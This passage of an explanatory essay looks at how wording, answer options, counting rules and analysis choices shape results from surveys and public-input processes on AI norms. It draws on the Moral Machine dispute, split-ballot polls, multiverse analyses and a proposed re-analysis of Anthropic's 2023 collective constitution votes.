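A share also doesn't show how far results differ, so it helps to report the size and spread of the effects too. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) reports both for 45 experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally. A different research team designed each experiment, and the organisers randomly assigned 18,123 participants among them. When the organisers analysed every study in the same way, they found a small harmful effect on average. At the conventional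 5% level, seven designs showed a harmful effect, two a beneficial one and 36 no detectable effect. The standard deviation of true effects between designs was 57% larger than the average standard error of a single study. The teams' ratings of the quality of one another's designs explained almost none of this variation.

In an earlier project, *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), fifteen teams designed studies to test five hypotheses, mostly about moral judgement and negotiation. For four of the hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions.

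Holzmeister and colleagues combine the spread between designs with sampling error in a single factor,

$$H = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}{\sigma^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error of one study and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effects across designs. Multiplying a study's standard error by $H$ accounts for the uncertainty about which design to use. In the invented example, 58% support has a margin of about 4 points either way. If true support varied across reasonable designs with a standard deviation of 5 points, $H$ would be about 2.5 and the margin about 11 points. The company could then no longer be confident that a majority would support the norm under a typical reasonable design.

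Holzmeister and colleagues found a median $H$ of 3.36 for design and 1.08 for differences between populations. The design figure comes from only the two crowd-sourced projects above, which measured experimental effects rather than opinions about norms, so it does not predict how much a public-input process will vary. In *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua dispute the comparison because estimates of variation between populations depend on which populations researchers sample.

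### Robust to what

A result can be robust to one design choice, meaning that it stays the same when that choice changes, but sensitive to another. For example, if 95% of the larger opinion group and 50% of the smaller one had accepted a statement, it would have failed under Anthropic's group-aware counting rule, although about 79% of all voters would have supported it. If rewording the statement changed nobody's vote, the verdict would be robust to that rewording but not to the counting rule.

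This can happen because the choices work in different ways. Wording affects how people understand a norm, and a witness affects what they know about it. A counting rule sets how much agreement is enough, without changing anyone's opinion. Testing one of these choices therefore reveals little about the others.

One choice can also alter the effect of another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two wordings get 58% and 47% support from people who have not read a briefing, but both get 57% from people who have. Support is sensitive to the wording only without the briefing. Holzmeister and colleagues assume that variation from different sources adds up, which leaves out such interactions. An organiser who tested the wordings only on briefed participants could accurately report that, at a 50% threshold, the verdict was robust to these two wordings after that briefing, but would have no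 evidence about a survey of unbriefed people.

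## Split-ballot experiments on AI norms

In a split-ballot experiment, researchers randomly assign survey respondents to different versions of a question and compare their answers. This is a cheap way to test a design choice that takes effect before people answer, because it needs only an ordinary survey. The method comes from opinion polling, where researchers have used it since at least the 1940s.

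Suppose one company asks people in March whether chatbots should refuse to give medical advice, and another asks in June whether companies should allow chatbots to give it. If the results conflict, the cause could be the wording, a difference in the sorts of people each company reached, or a news story in May that changed people's minds. Random assignment removes the last two explanations, because everyone answers in the same period and only chance decides who sees which version. Both groups should then contain similar shares of older people, conservatives and heavy users of chatbots, and should also be similar in traits that nobody measured. The standard error allows for the small differences that still arise by chance.

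Each respondent should see only one version, because someone who sees both may adjust the second answer to fit the first. Researchers also shouldn't exclude people for reasons connected with the version they saw. If a confusing version makes more people give up, those who finish it may be more patient or better educated than those who finish the other.

Large polling organisations already randomise parts of their questionnaires. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey on AI, each panel member randomly received one of two forms. People with one form said whether they used Claude, Copilot and Character.ai, while people with the other said whether they used Gemini, Meta AI and Grok. When Pew asked about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, it also reversed the order of the answers for some people, so that they read "Very negative" first instead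 of "Very positive", and recorded which order each person saw. Comparing those two groups would show whether the order affected people's answers. To test wording, Pew would only need to word a question differently on each form.

### How many people a test needs

A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The chance that an experiment detects a difference of a given size is its power, and researchers often aim for 80%. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the true levels of support under two versions, the number of people needed for each version is approximately

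$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}.$$

A 95% interval excludes zero only if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors. In 20% of experiments, the observed difference falls short of the true one by more than 0.84 standard errors by chance. A true difference of 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84) therefore gives an interval that excludes zero 80% of the time.

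If support is 55% under one version and 45% under the other, the formula gives about 390 people per version. Detecting a 5-point difference requires about four times as many, roughly 1,570 per version. Testing whether a wording effect differs by 10 points between two equal halves of the sample, such as people who have read a briefing and people who have not, also requires about 1,570 per version.

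By these numbers, most assemblies are too small for a split-ballot experiment. If the organisers of the South Australian nuclear jury had divided its 328 members between two wordings, they could have reliably detected only a difference of about 15 points or more, even if the jurors had never spoken to one another. Anthropic's sample of about 1,000 was large enough to detect a 9-point difference between two wordings of a statement, but only if the organisers had shown that statement to everyone and everyone had voted on it. A typical participant judged only about one in eight of the statements, which would leave around 60 votes per wording.

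### The Moral Machine dispute

A dispute about self-driving cars shows how much survey results can depend on the answers offered. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used an online game to find out what people thought a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. They collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each round, a player saw an accident with two possible outcomes and clicked on the one they preferred. In one accident, the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

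The accidents varied in nine ways:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status
- people crossing legally or jaywalkers
- passengers or pedestrians
- staying on course or swerving

A single accident usually mixed several of these, so the researchers separated their influence with conjoint analysis. This method randomly varies many features of the options and estimates from people's choices how much each feature matters. For age, they calculated

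$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old}),$$

where both probabilities are averages over all the other features. The result was 0.49. If young characters always faced old ones, this would mean that players spared the young about three times in four. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players also favoured women and people of higher status, though less strongly.

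Conjoint analysis randomises the content of the options, so it measures what people want, not how far their answers depend on the format of the question. One survey can test both. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint study of AI regulation by researchers at Stockholm University and the University of Gothenburg, also randomised the order in which people saw the policy features. By contrast, every player in the Moral Machine faced the same format, in which the car had to favour one side.

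Awad and colleagues offered their results as guidance for policymakers. They pointed out that the public's preference for sparing the young clashed with a German ethics commission's 2017 proposal that self-driving cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. However, players had no way to say that the car should ignore age. Awad and colleagues did not think policymakers had to follow the public, but they warned of a strong backlash if a car sacrificed children.

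Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether answers changed when participants could choose to treat lives equally. They recruited samples that roughly matched the populations of the United States and the United Kingdom in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons. They asked about eight features, such as gender, separately instead of mixing them in one accident. A random half of the participants had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

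When participants had to favour one side, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine results, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. When they could choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for every other feature except the number of lives, where most wanted the car to save more people.

Bigman and Gray excluded 647 people who failed attention checks, which could have weakened the randomisation. One check asked whether equal treatment had been among the options, and someone's chance of failing it may have depended on the version they saw. But the exclusions cannot explain the result for gender. Even if all 647 had been in the equal-treatment group and had rejected equal treatment, about 64% of the enlarged group would still have chosen it.

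The two percentages are compatible with stable opinions, because a person can consistently think that the car should ignore gender and that, if it must favour someone, it should favour women. By the test in the previous section, the two groups answered different questions. The conclusion people draw from the answers, however, depends on the design. The forced choice seems to show that people want self-driving cars to save women over men, but almost everyone rejected that preference when they could. Bigman and Gray make the same point with a thought experiment. If the Moral Machine had forced people to choose between killing black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody should conclude from that that people want racist cars.

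### The reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), conceded that Moral Machine players had no way to state a preference for equality. They added that players who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves and decided by the other features. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the results. They also defended the forced choice, arguing that it measures how much each consideration weighs against the others when they conflict, whereas Bigman and Gray asked about each one alone.

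Awad and colleagues objected mainly to the wording of the third answer. The first two answers specified whom the car should "kill", but the third referred only to treating lives equally, without using that word. They thought this made it more attractive, and suggested that it could just as accurately have been worded to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

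Bigman and Gray anticipated part of this objection. In another study, with 843 Americans, they changed the third answer so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. Awad and colleagues calculated that the new wording reduced support for the equality answer by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

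That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because participants were not randomly assigned to the two wordings. The participants who read "treat equally" were a balanced sample of Americans and Britons in April 2019. Those who read the revised wording in July were Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some of the drop may reflect the difference between these groups. Bigman and Gray could have ruled this out by giving each wording to a random half of one sample.

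Awad and colleagues also published new data from the Moral Machine. After 13 decisions, players could open a page with a slider for each of the nine features. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and players could set it in the middle to express indifference. The final settings of 585,531 players matched most of the earlier results. They clearly favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over jaywalkers. The most common setting was the middle for gender, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and swerving versus staying on course, where players' decisions in the game had shown only weak preferences. The one clear discrepancy was in social status, where players had favoured high-status characters in their decisions but most often chose equality on the slider.

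The slider page avoided the word "kill", but it had other weaknesses. Each slider started at a position the game had estimated from the player's own choices, which may have influenced the final setting. More than 99% of these players moved at least one slider, but that does not show that they reconsidered all nine. Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each slider using only the players who had moved it, and the pattern stayed the same. But the players had just made 13 forced choices and volunteered to explain them, so they may have wanted their settings to be consistent with those choices.

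Bigman and Gray established that the verdicts on gender, fitness and status depend on whether people can choose equality, and the slider results agree on all three. Awad and colleagues gave good reason to suspect that the popularity of equality depends on how it is described, and showed that some strong preferences survive in a format that allows equality. One of these is the preference for humans over pets, but Bigman and Gray did not ask about it, so the only evidence for it comes from the sliders and the forced choices. Choosing between humans and pets in a road accident is also unusual. The wording experiments on slaughterhouse bans, discussed later, concern a more ordinary conflict between human and animal interests.

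### What "equal treatment" means

The finding on age remained in dispute, partly because "treat equally" does not specify what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that most people who choose this answer want the car to be impartial, with personal characteristics having no influence on its decision. But several rules are impartial. Suppose a woman is in the car's path and it can save her only by swerving into a man. If the rule is to stay on course, the woman dies. If the car chooses at random, each has an equal chance of survival. The car could also alternate between the two options from one accident to the next.

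In a new study with Paulo and Kirchmair, Bigman replaced the vague third answer with one of three impartial rules, which were staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating. Participants chose the impartial answer 68% of the time overall, with 76% choosing it when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant random choice, and 61% when it meant alternation. For gender, 90% of answers were impartial, but for age only 41% were, and the rest favoured the young.

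| Available answer that ignores age | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| None (Moral Machine game) | Not possible |
| "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" (Bigman and Gray) | 77% |
| Decide whom to save and kill without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray) | 61% |
| Stay on course, choose randomly or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 41% |

A company that adopted the rule most people favoured would have programmed its cars to ignore age after either of Bigman and Gray's versions, but to favour children after the version by Paulo and colleagues. The figure from Paulo and colleagues is imprecise because only 102 people took part, and its margin of error could be up to about 10 points either way. Those participants also saw all nine combinations of dilemma and rule, so the study was not a split-ballot experiment. Paulo and colleagues consider their results on age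 hard to compare with the earlier ones. Still, the drop from 77% to 41% is far too large for chance alone to explain. The participants, the wording and the rules all changed between the studies, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

### Who should settle moral disagreements

An AI developer could ask the public how society should settle disagreements about norms instead of asking about particular norms. In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) surveyed about 1,000 online workers in the United States. Respondents judged whether a good social policy is one that comes from, for instance, an elected government, a debate between well-intentioned experts, or a long period of thought. On average, they agreed with most of the seven such mechanisms. A further scenario described a future society of wise and well-meaning people whose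 mechanism reached the opposite of the respondent's own view on abortion. Respondents still leaned towards agreement with every mechanism except asking friends and family. The researchers took this as a reason to align AI systems with such a mechanism instead of with particular moral beliefs.

Hobbhahn and Landgrebe worried that their survey results were inflated because people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. They tried to undermine the results with a follow-up survey that randomly assigned participants to one of three versions. One repeated the original question, another switched the order of agreement and disagreement, and the third asked how good the resulting policy would be. The answers did not differ much, which the researchers call mild evidence that the original findings are robust. They add that other phrasings might still matter.

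The researchers then tried to lower agreement. They again randomly assigned some participants to read that the mechanism would produce the opposite of their view on abortion, and others to read only a reminder to answer truthfully. The reminder made little difference, but reading about the abortion outcome lowered agreement. In another set of versions, agreement was lower than in the original survey when the decision-makers had different political or moral views from the respondent, and when the question included a reminder that humans have flaws.

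The adversarial versions mostly change the question. Someone can consistently support decisions by an elected government in general but oppose them when everyone in that government rejects her moral views. Lower agreement therefore shows that people's support is conditional, which a company would want to know before claiming that the public accepts a mechanism whatever it decides. But the reminder that humans have flaws gives respondents no new information, so its effect is better evidence of sensitivity to design, although the comparison was with an earlier survey instead of a random group in the same survey.

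Agreement fell most clearly when AI systems replaced humans as the decision-makers. The original scenario described a future society where everyone is much smarter than the smartest people today, better educated than today's professors, and trying to find the best solution. In the new scenario, "benevolent AIs" with the same virtues made all the decisions. From the much lower agreement, the researchers conclude that participants trusted humans far more than AI systems with decisions that affect a whole society.

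Participants probably objected to rule by AI, but the two scenarios being compared came from different surveys and differed in more than the word "AI". In the human scenario, everyone was wise and had their physical needs met. The AI scenario did not mention people's needs, and it took every decision away from humans. Some respondents may have objected to losing their say, and might also have objected to a small group of benevolent humans making every decision. A split-ballot experiment that added this as a third version would separate objections to AI from objections to losing a say.

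In a third survey from the same project, also called *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, 1,000 participants were asked directly about instructions for AI systems. The survey used two phrasings, one about how an AI system should work and the other about which system people would trust. Letting the company that built the system choose the instructions did very badly under both phrasings, and worse under the one about trust.

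### Varying the alternatives in AI policy polls

Whether a poll finds majority support for an AI policy can depend on the alternative it offers. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. In the poll, 57% favoured banning a local data centre when the alternative was to build it with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% favoured the ban when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, which 47% preferred.

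As in the Moral Machine dispute, both results can be accurate. Someone who prefers a regulated data centre to a ban, and a ban to an unregulated data centre, will oppose the ban in one comparison and support it in the other. The headline "most voters want to ban data centres" would be true only of the comparison with an unregulated data centre.

The poll was probably not a split-ballot experiment. The AI Policy Institute reports the full sample of 1,007 for every result, which suggests that the same people answered both questions. If so, at least 19% chose the ban in one comparison but not the other. An experiment in which each person saw only one comparison would show whether support for the ban depends on having just considered the other comparison.

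The institute also argues that support for federal oversight of advanced AI persists across eight framings, where it ranged from 59% to 78%. This is useful evidence that majorities favour several forms of oversight. But some of the framings describe different policies, such as national-security testing of the most capable models, which had the lowest support. The range therefore reflects differences in policy as well as wording.

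The institute's wording may also have raised some of the figures. In one question, 78% chose mandatory standards and 8% chose no regulation. The standards option mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, and few people would vote against preventing bioweapons. The alternative placed all responsibility on users. The institute could measure the effect of the phrase about bioweapons and human control by removing it for a random half of the respondents and leaving everything else unchanged. With about 500 people in each half, it would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point difference.

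### From questions to discussions

Researchers can use the same method to test a briefing. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants gave their views on AI, read a randomly chosen packet of information and gave their views again. Some packets described AI systems in human terms and others avoided such language. Half of these packets were about language models and half about recommendation systems. A further packet stressed severe risks to society. The researchers could then compare how far each packet changed participants' views.

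A split-ballot experiment varies what organisers ask or tell people before they answer, but participants read and answer alone, so it cannot show how discussion changes the effect of wording. In an assembly, someone may notice that a question is loaded and point it out to the rest. A loaded question could also set the terms of the whole discussion and have a larger effect than it would in a survey. To find out which happens, researchers have to vary the wording between whole assemblies.

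## Multiverse analysis of data already collected

Split-ballot experiments test choices that take effect before people answer. Organisers make other choices once they have the votes, such as how much agreement to require. A researcher can test these with a multiverse analysis, which runs the same votes through every reasonable combination of those choices.

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) breaks the procedure into four steps. The researcher lists the decisions that someone could have made differently, finds defensible alternatives for each, discards combinations that make no sense, and runs the analysis once for each remaining combination. This gives a distribution of results instead of a single one, and the researcher can then work out which decisions explain the spread. Six decisions with three options each already give 729 combinations, and a researcher who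 cannot run them all can draw a random sample.

### Where the method comes from

Multiverse analysis had a forerunner in economics called extreme bounds analysis. Leamer proposed it in 1983 to summarise how much an estimate depends on which variables a researcher includes in a regression. The word "multiverse" comes from psychology. In 2016 Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel re-analysed a study that had linked women's fertility and relationship status to their political attitudes. According to Rohrer and colleagues, who include Gelman, the team took alternative analysis choices from the original researchers' earlier papers and ran 120 to 210 versions of the analyses. The team wanted to show what else those researchers could plausibly have reported, not to find the right answer about fertility and politics.

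Gelman and Loken compared data analysis to a "garden of forking paths". Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data may run only one, in good faith, but would have chosen a different one if the data had been different. The same can happen to an organiser who sets a consensus threshold after looking at the votes.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed a similar method, specification curve analysis. It plots the estimates from all the analyses in order of size and marks the choices behind each one, so that readers can see which choices go with high or low estimates. They applied it to a much-publicised claim that hurricanes with feminine names cause more damage than those with masculine names. The claim did not hold up across reasonable analyses.

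Researchers soon began to use such analyses to support claims as well as attack them. Rohrer used a specification curve to argue that birth order makes almost no difference to narrow personality traits such as risk-taking. For nearly every trait, the vast majority of analyses found no significant difference. The curve also showed which analyses a researcher could have picked to report almost any result. A company could likewise use a multiverse to defend a norm, but this would be persuasive only if the results mostly agreed. Rohrer and colleagues also warn that researchers may leave out a multiverse that does not support their conclusion.

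### Which analyses belong together

The results depend heavily on which options the researcher includes. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve on three datasets and concluded that adolescents' use of digital technology has only a small association with their well-being. Twenge and colleagues questioned some of their choices, ran their own curve on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Part of the disagreement is over which question to ask, since "digital technology" includes much besides social media, and an average over all adolescents can hide an association among girls.

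Adding more analyses does not solve this problem. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) ran 3.6 billion combinations on questions in political science and reported that results varied widely. Auspurg objected that most of the combinations were inferior. Once she had fixed a clear question, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation. A researcher can also make a result look too stable. Linde and colleagues imagine someone who calculates the mean of a billion numbers a million times, each time leaving out one number close to the mean. The million results would agree almost perfectly, but the exercise would not test anything.

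Del Giudice and Gangestad's remedy is to pool only equivalent options. Where options are not equally justified, or researchers are unsure whether they are, each option gets its own multiverse. This keeps answers to different questions separate, but leaves readers with several sets of results to interpret.

Hall and colleagues (2022), who surveyed published multiverses, advise treating a result as possible if even one justified analysis produces it, and not treating it as probable because many do. One reasonable analysis that reaches a different verdict from the rest is therefore enough to establish the first premise of the steering objection. The dispute is then over whether that analysis is reasonable.

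### One model with many fairness scores

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, used a multiverse to show how much a developer could gain by choosing how to evaluate a system. They trained models on US census data to predict whether people under 65 with low incomes had public health insurance, and measured how fairly each model treated different racial groups. Their measure, the equalized odds difference, is

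$$EOD = \max\left(\max_{g,h}|TPR_g - TPR_h|,\; \max_{g,h}|FPR_g - FPR_h|\right).$$

Here $TPR_g$ is the share of insured people in group $g$ whom the model correctly labels as insured, and $FPR_g$ is the share of uninsured people in that group whom it wrongly labels as insured. The measure is the largest gap between any two groups $g$ and $h$ on either rate. It is 0 if both rates are the same in every group, and 1 if the model is as unfair as possible by this measure.

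The team varied three decisions about the evaluation. An evaluator could compare white people with everyone else or every racial group with every other, keep or drop certain small groups, and use the full test data or one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles. These choices give 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate a model without changing any of its predictions. The team applied all 28 to each of 61,440 models, which produced about 1.7 million scores. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart, and for 5.8% they were 0 and 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the team's standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another.

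Some of this spread probably comes from very small groups. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data. If only a handful of its members are in the test data, a few predictions can move its error rate from 0 to 1, which will affect a measure of the largest gap between any two groups. Testing a model only in Los Angeles also measures something different from testing it on the full data. The results therefore show that a developer could practise what Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking", which is choosing the evaluation that makes a discriminating model look fair, but they do not show that fairness is impossible to measure. To expose fairness hacking, it makes sense to include every evaluation a developer might try, even those that measure different things.

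In a separate analysis of how developers build the models, Simson and colleagues split the variation in fairness scores into parts due to each decision and each combination of decisions. How developers divided the data into training and test sets explained 37.5% of the variation, and the cut-off for labelling someone as insured explained 8.1%. The interaction of these two decisions explained another 31.3%. One cut-off gave the fairest models on average under most ways of dividing the data but the least fair under another. Testing each decision separately, with the other fixed, would have missed this. Estimates from a random 1% of the combinations matched the full results almost perfectly for the important decisions, so even a very large multiverse can be practical to analyse.

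Researchers can involve the public in choosing the options. For *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input* (2025), Simson, Draxler and colleagues asked volunteers on a citizen-science website about design decisions for the same health-insurance task. Four decisions about the model gave 16,352 possible models, and the team showed how to remove the options that a wide majority of volunteers found unacceptable. Organisers of a public-input process could ask participants about counting rules in the same way, ideally before anyone knows which norms each rule would favour.

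### Three social science studies re-analysed

Linde and colleagues re-analysed three published studies that used complex computational methods. The table has four rows because one study had two hypotheses. The 144 combinations in the table match the 144 in the later example only by coincidence.

| Original claim | Combinations | What the re-analysis found |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets cover China more if their country trades more with it | 144 | All estimates agreed in direction, though some intervals included zero |
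| Helpful children have more friends in their class | 324 | All but 5 intervals excluded zero, in the direction claimed |
| Children are friends with classmates who are about as helpful as they are | 324 | Only 47 intervals excluded zero, in the direction claimed |
| Politicians from left-leaning parties show more communion, roughly warmth towards others | 960 | Most estimates agreed in direction, but their size depended on the language technology used |

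The claim about China held up well. About two-thirds of the estimates were larger than the original one. Nearly all the intervals that included zero came from analyses that measured trade by exports and counted an article as covering China only if it contained at least ten matching keywords.

The claim about similarly helpful friends was the least robust. Support for it depended most on how the researchers measured the difference in helpfulness between two children. With the original measure, the plain difference between their scores, 41 of 162 intervals supported the claim. With the squared difference, only 6 of 162 did. But many of these intervals were wide because they rested on little data. The statistical model often fails to fit a classroom's friendships, so the original study used only 12 of its 34 classrooms, and the re-analyses used between 3 and 12. The re-analysis shows that the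 evidence for the claim is fragile, but it doesn't show that children ignore helpfulness when they choose friends.

Failed analyses are worth reporting. In the China study, some combinations never produced an estimate because the software got stuck. Researchers who run into this usually change a setting until the analysis works and don't report the failure. A similar failure in a public-input process would be a statement with too few votes in one opinion group to give a usable score. An organiser who drops the statement should say so, because a minority may have cared about it.

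### 144 analyses of the 2023 constitution

The published votes from Anthropic's 2023 experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project suit this method. What follows is a plan for a multiverse analysis of them, and the results in it are invented where marked. The plan covers five choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Exclusions (2) | The team's exclusions; only people who voted too fast to have read the statements |
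| Moderation (3) | The team's decisions; only those accepted statements that a second moderator also accepts; the team's decisions plus any rejected statement that had already received 50 votes |
| Opinion groups (3) | None; two; three |
| Threshold (4) | Two-thirds, 75%, 85% or 90% agreement |
| Duplicates (2) | Select statements and then merge similar ones; merge similar ones, pool their votes and then select |

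Multiplying the options gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 144 analyses. Before running them, the researcher also needs a fixed list of the ideas that the statements express, so that she can follow each idea from one analysis to the next.

The analysis should test different exclusion rules because Huang and colleagues said in their post that they had removed "invalid participants" but didn't give the rule they used. The opinion groups in the raw data had 1,094 members and the paper has 1,002 participants, so they may have removed about 90 people. According to the Computational Democracy Project, Polis exports include a voter number, a statement number and a time for every vote. If the published files follow this format, the analysis could include a rule that excludes participants based on how fast they voted.

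The threshold needs care. The team's group-aware consensus ($GAC$) multiplies the groups' levels of agreement, so its cut-off of 0.723 demands more agreement within each group when there are more groups. A researcher who used 0.723 throughout would mistake a change in strictness for an effect of grouping. She can avoid this by choosing a level of agreement $t$ for each group and accepting a statement $s$ if

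$$GAC(s) \geq t^{|G|},$$

where $|G|$ is the number of groups. For $t = 0.85$, the required score is 0.85 without groups, about 0.72 with two groups and about 0.61 with three.

The median score of 0.70 suggests that the threshold matters a lot. With two groups, a 75% threshold corresponds to a score of 0.56, so at least half of the statements would pass. Fewer than half would pass at 85%.

Grouping may matter less for most statements. Huang and colleagues also calculated a polarisation index for each statement,

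$$PI = 1 - \left|\frac{n_{\text{agree}} - n_{\text{disagree}}}{n_{\text{total}}}\right|,$$

which is 1 when equal numbers agree and disagree and 0 when everyone votes the same way. The median was 0.25, so on a typical statement the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. With so few dissenters, most ways of dividing the participants would leave a large majority on the same side in each big group. The few contested statements, such as those on individual liberty and the common good, are more likely to depend on how the analyst draws the groups.

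### Reading the survival shares

The simplest report gives, for each idea, the share of the 144 analyses in which it survives. The results below are invented, and each threshold has 36 analyses:

| Idea | Two-thirds | 75% | 85% | 90% | All 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 36 | 36 | 30 | 96% |
| B | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 50% |

Ideas B and C have the same overall share for different reasons. About 80% of every group agrees with B, so it passes at a 75% threshold and fails at 85%, whatever the analyst's other choices. Idea C comes from three similar statements with equal numbers of votes. One is well worded and has 95% support in every group, but the other two have 50%. If the analyst selects statements before merging them, C passes at every threshold because the popular wording does. If she pools the votes first, average support is 65% and C fails even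 at the two-thirds threshold.

To find the cause, the researcher can compare pairs of analyses that differ in only one choice and count how often the verdict changes. The verdict on B changes only when the threshold differs, while the verdict on C changes every time the treatment of duplicates differs and at no other time. The verdict on B therefore depends on how much agreement a norm needs, which is a question of principle. For C, the problem is with the statements, and the organisers could fix it by asking people to vote on one clear version.

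Del Giudice and Gangestad's advice implies that the last column should not be the main result, because "two-thirds of people accept this norm" and "nine-tenths of people accept this norm" are different claims. It is better to report each threshold separately and say which one the company uses when it announces that the public accepts a norm. The choice between overall support and agreement across groups calls for similar treatment.

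A survival share also does not account for sampling error. The 38,252 votes amount to at most about 139 per statement, of which the smaller opinion group would have cast about 49 if voting was even. For a statement that 85% of each group supports, the group-aware score would have a margin of error of about 0.1 either way. Many statements lie within that distance of the cut-off, including any near the median. An idea could therefore survive all 144 analyses of these votes and still fail in a sample of another thousand Americans. The researcher can estimate this risk by resampling the existing participants at random, with repeats allowed, and running all 144 analyses on each new sample.

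### Rival rules for choosing opinions

The 144 analyses all score statements one at a time. Some organisers instead want a short list that represents the participants as a whole, for instance to show to a company's board. Different kinds of algorithm for choosing this list can produce completely different lists from the same votes.

Suppose 90 people vote and the organiser has room for three statements. Sixty people approve of $a$, $b$ and $c$, which say much the same thing. The other thirty approve of $d$. Half of each camp also approves of $e$. An engagement rule picks the statements with the most approvals, which are $a$, $b$ and $c$, and leaves thirty people with nothing they support. A bridging rule favours agreement across camps, so it ranks $e$ first. A rule based on justified representation, an idea from voting theory, requires that whenever a third of the participants all approve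 of the same statement, at least one of those participants approves of something on the list of three. A common way to meet this requirement is to pick $a$ and then $d$, because all thirty people who do not support $a$ support $d$.

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared such rules using real votes from Remesh, a platform on which Americans had answered open questions about the right to protest and voted on a few of one another's answers. On the two most controversial questions, the engagement rule left about as many people without a statement they supported as random selection did, or more, while the bridging rule did better. Rules based on justified representation usually left out the fewest people when the list was very short, but for somewhat longer lists a rule that sought only variety could do better than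 some of them. No rule was best on every criterion, but Hafid and colleagues think that one they designed offers the best compromise for short lists.

Each person voted on only a few answers, so Remesh had predicted most of the votes with a statistical model, and errors in those predictions could favour one rule over another. Hafid and colleagues repeated the comparison on complete votes from an online citizens' assembly in the UK and got similar results, which reduces this worry. The differences probably matter less for a document like the 2023 constitution, because almost everyone will find something to support in a list of 75 principles.

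### When a language model does the summarising

An organiser can also use a language model for this, but must then choose the model, the wording of the prompt and the order of the comments. Hafid and colleagues tried using ChatGPT to select opinions but left it out of their main comparison because it sometimes returned fewer than they had asked for. They did not test written summaries, but they cite Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that language models under-represent minority views when they summarise deliberations.

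In the last of their three re-analyses, Linde and colleagues provide more detailed evidence from a simpler task, labelling politicians' sentences. Two of the models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, consistently gave lower estimates than the other methods. Another, Teuken, failed to return a usable label for more than half of the sentences. These failures were unevenly spread across political parties, so leaving out the affected sentences could bias a comparison between parties. Linde and colleagues also cite Baumann and colleagues (2025), who found that researchers could reach different conclusions by switching models or prompting strategies. Summarising a deliberation involves more judgement than labelling a sentence, so it may well be at least as sensitive to these choices, but labelling experiments cannot establish that.

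A direct test would be inexpensive. A researcher could give three models the same comments under three differently worded prompts and in 20 random orders, which makes 180 summaries. Raters who do not know which settings produced a summary would record whether it mentions a particular view, such as one that 10% of participants hold. If most summaries include the view when the comments expressing it come early, but few do when they come late, order affects the result. The researcher would also need to repeat some runs with nothing changed, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

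Others can check such a test only if they can still run the same model. Linde and colleagues left out two models from the original study, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, because they could not run them on their own computers and considered the results impossible to reproduce. An organiser who relies on a company's online service should at least keep every prompt and output, since the company may change or withdraw the model.

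### Statements that nobody submitted

Re-analysis can use only the data that someone kept. Linde and colleagues faced this limit with the study of children's friendships. The original researchers had published each classroom's friendship network but not the survey answers they had built it from, so nobody else could test how they had combined the answers.

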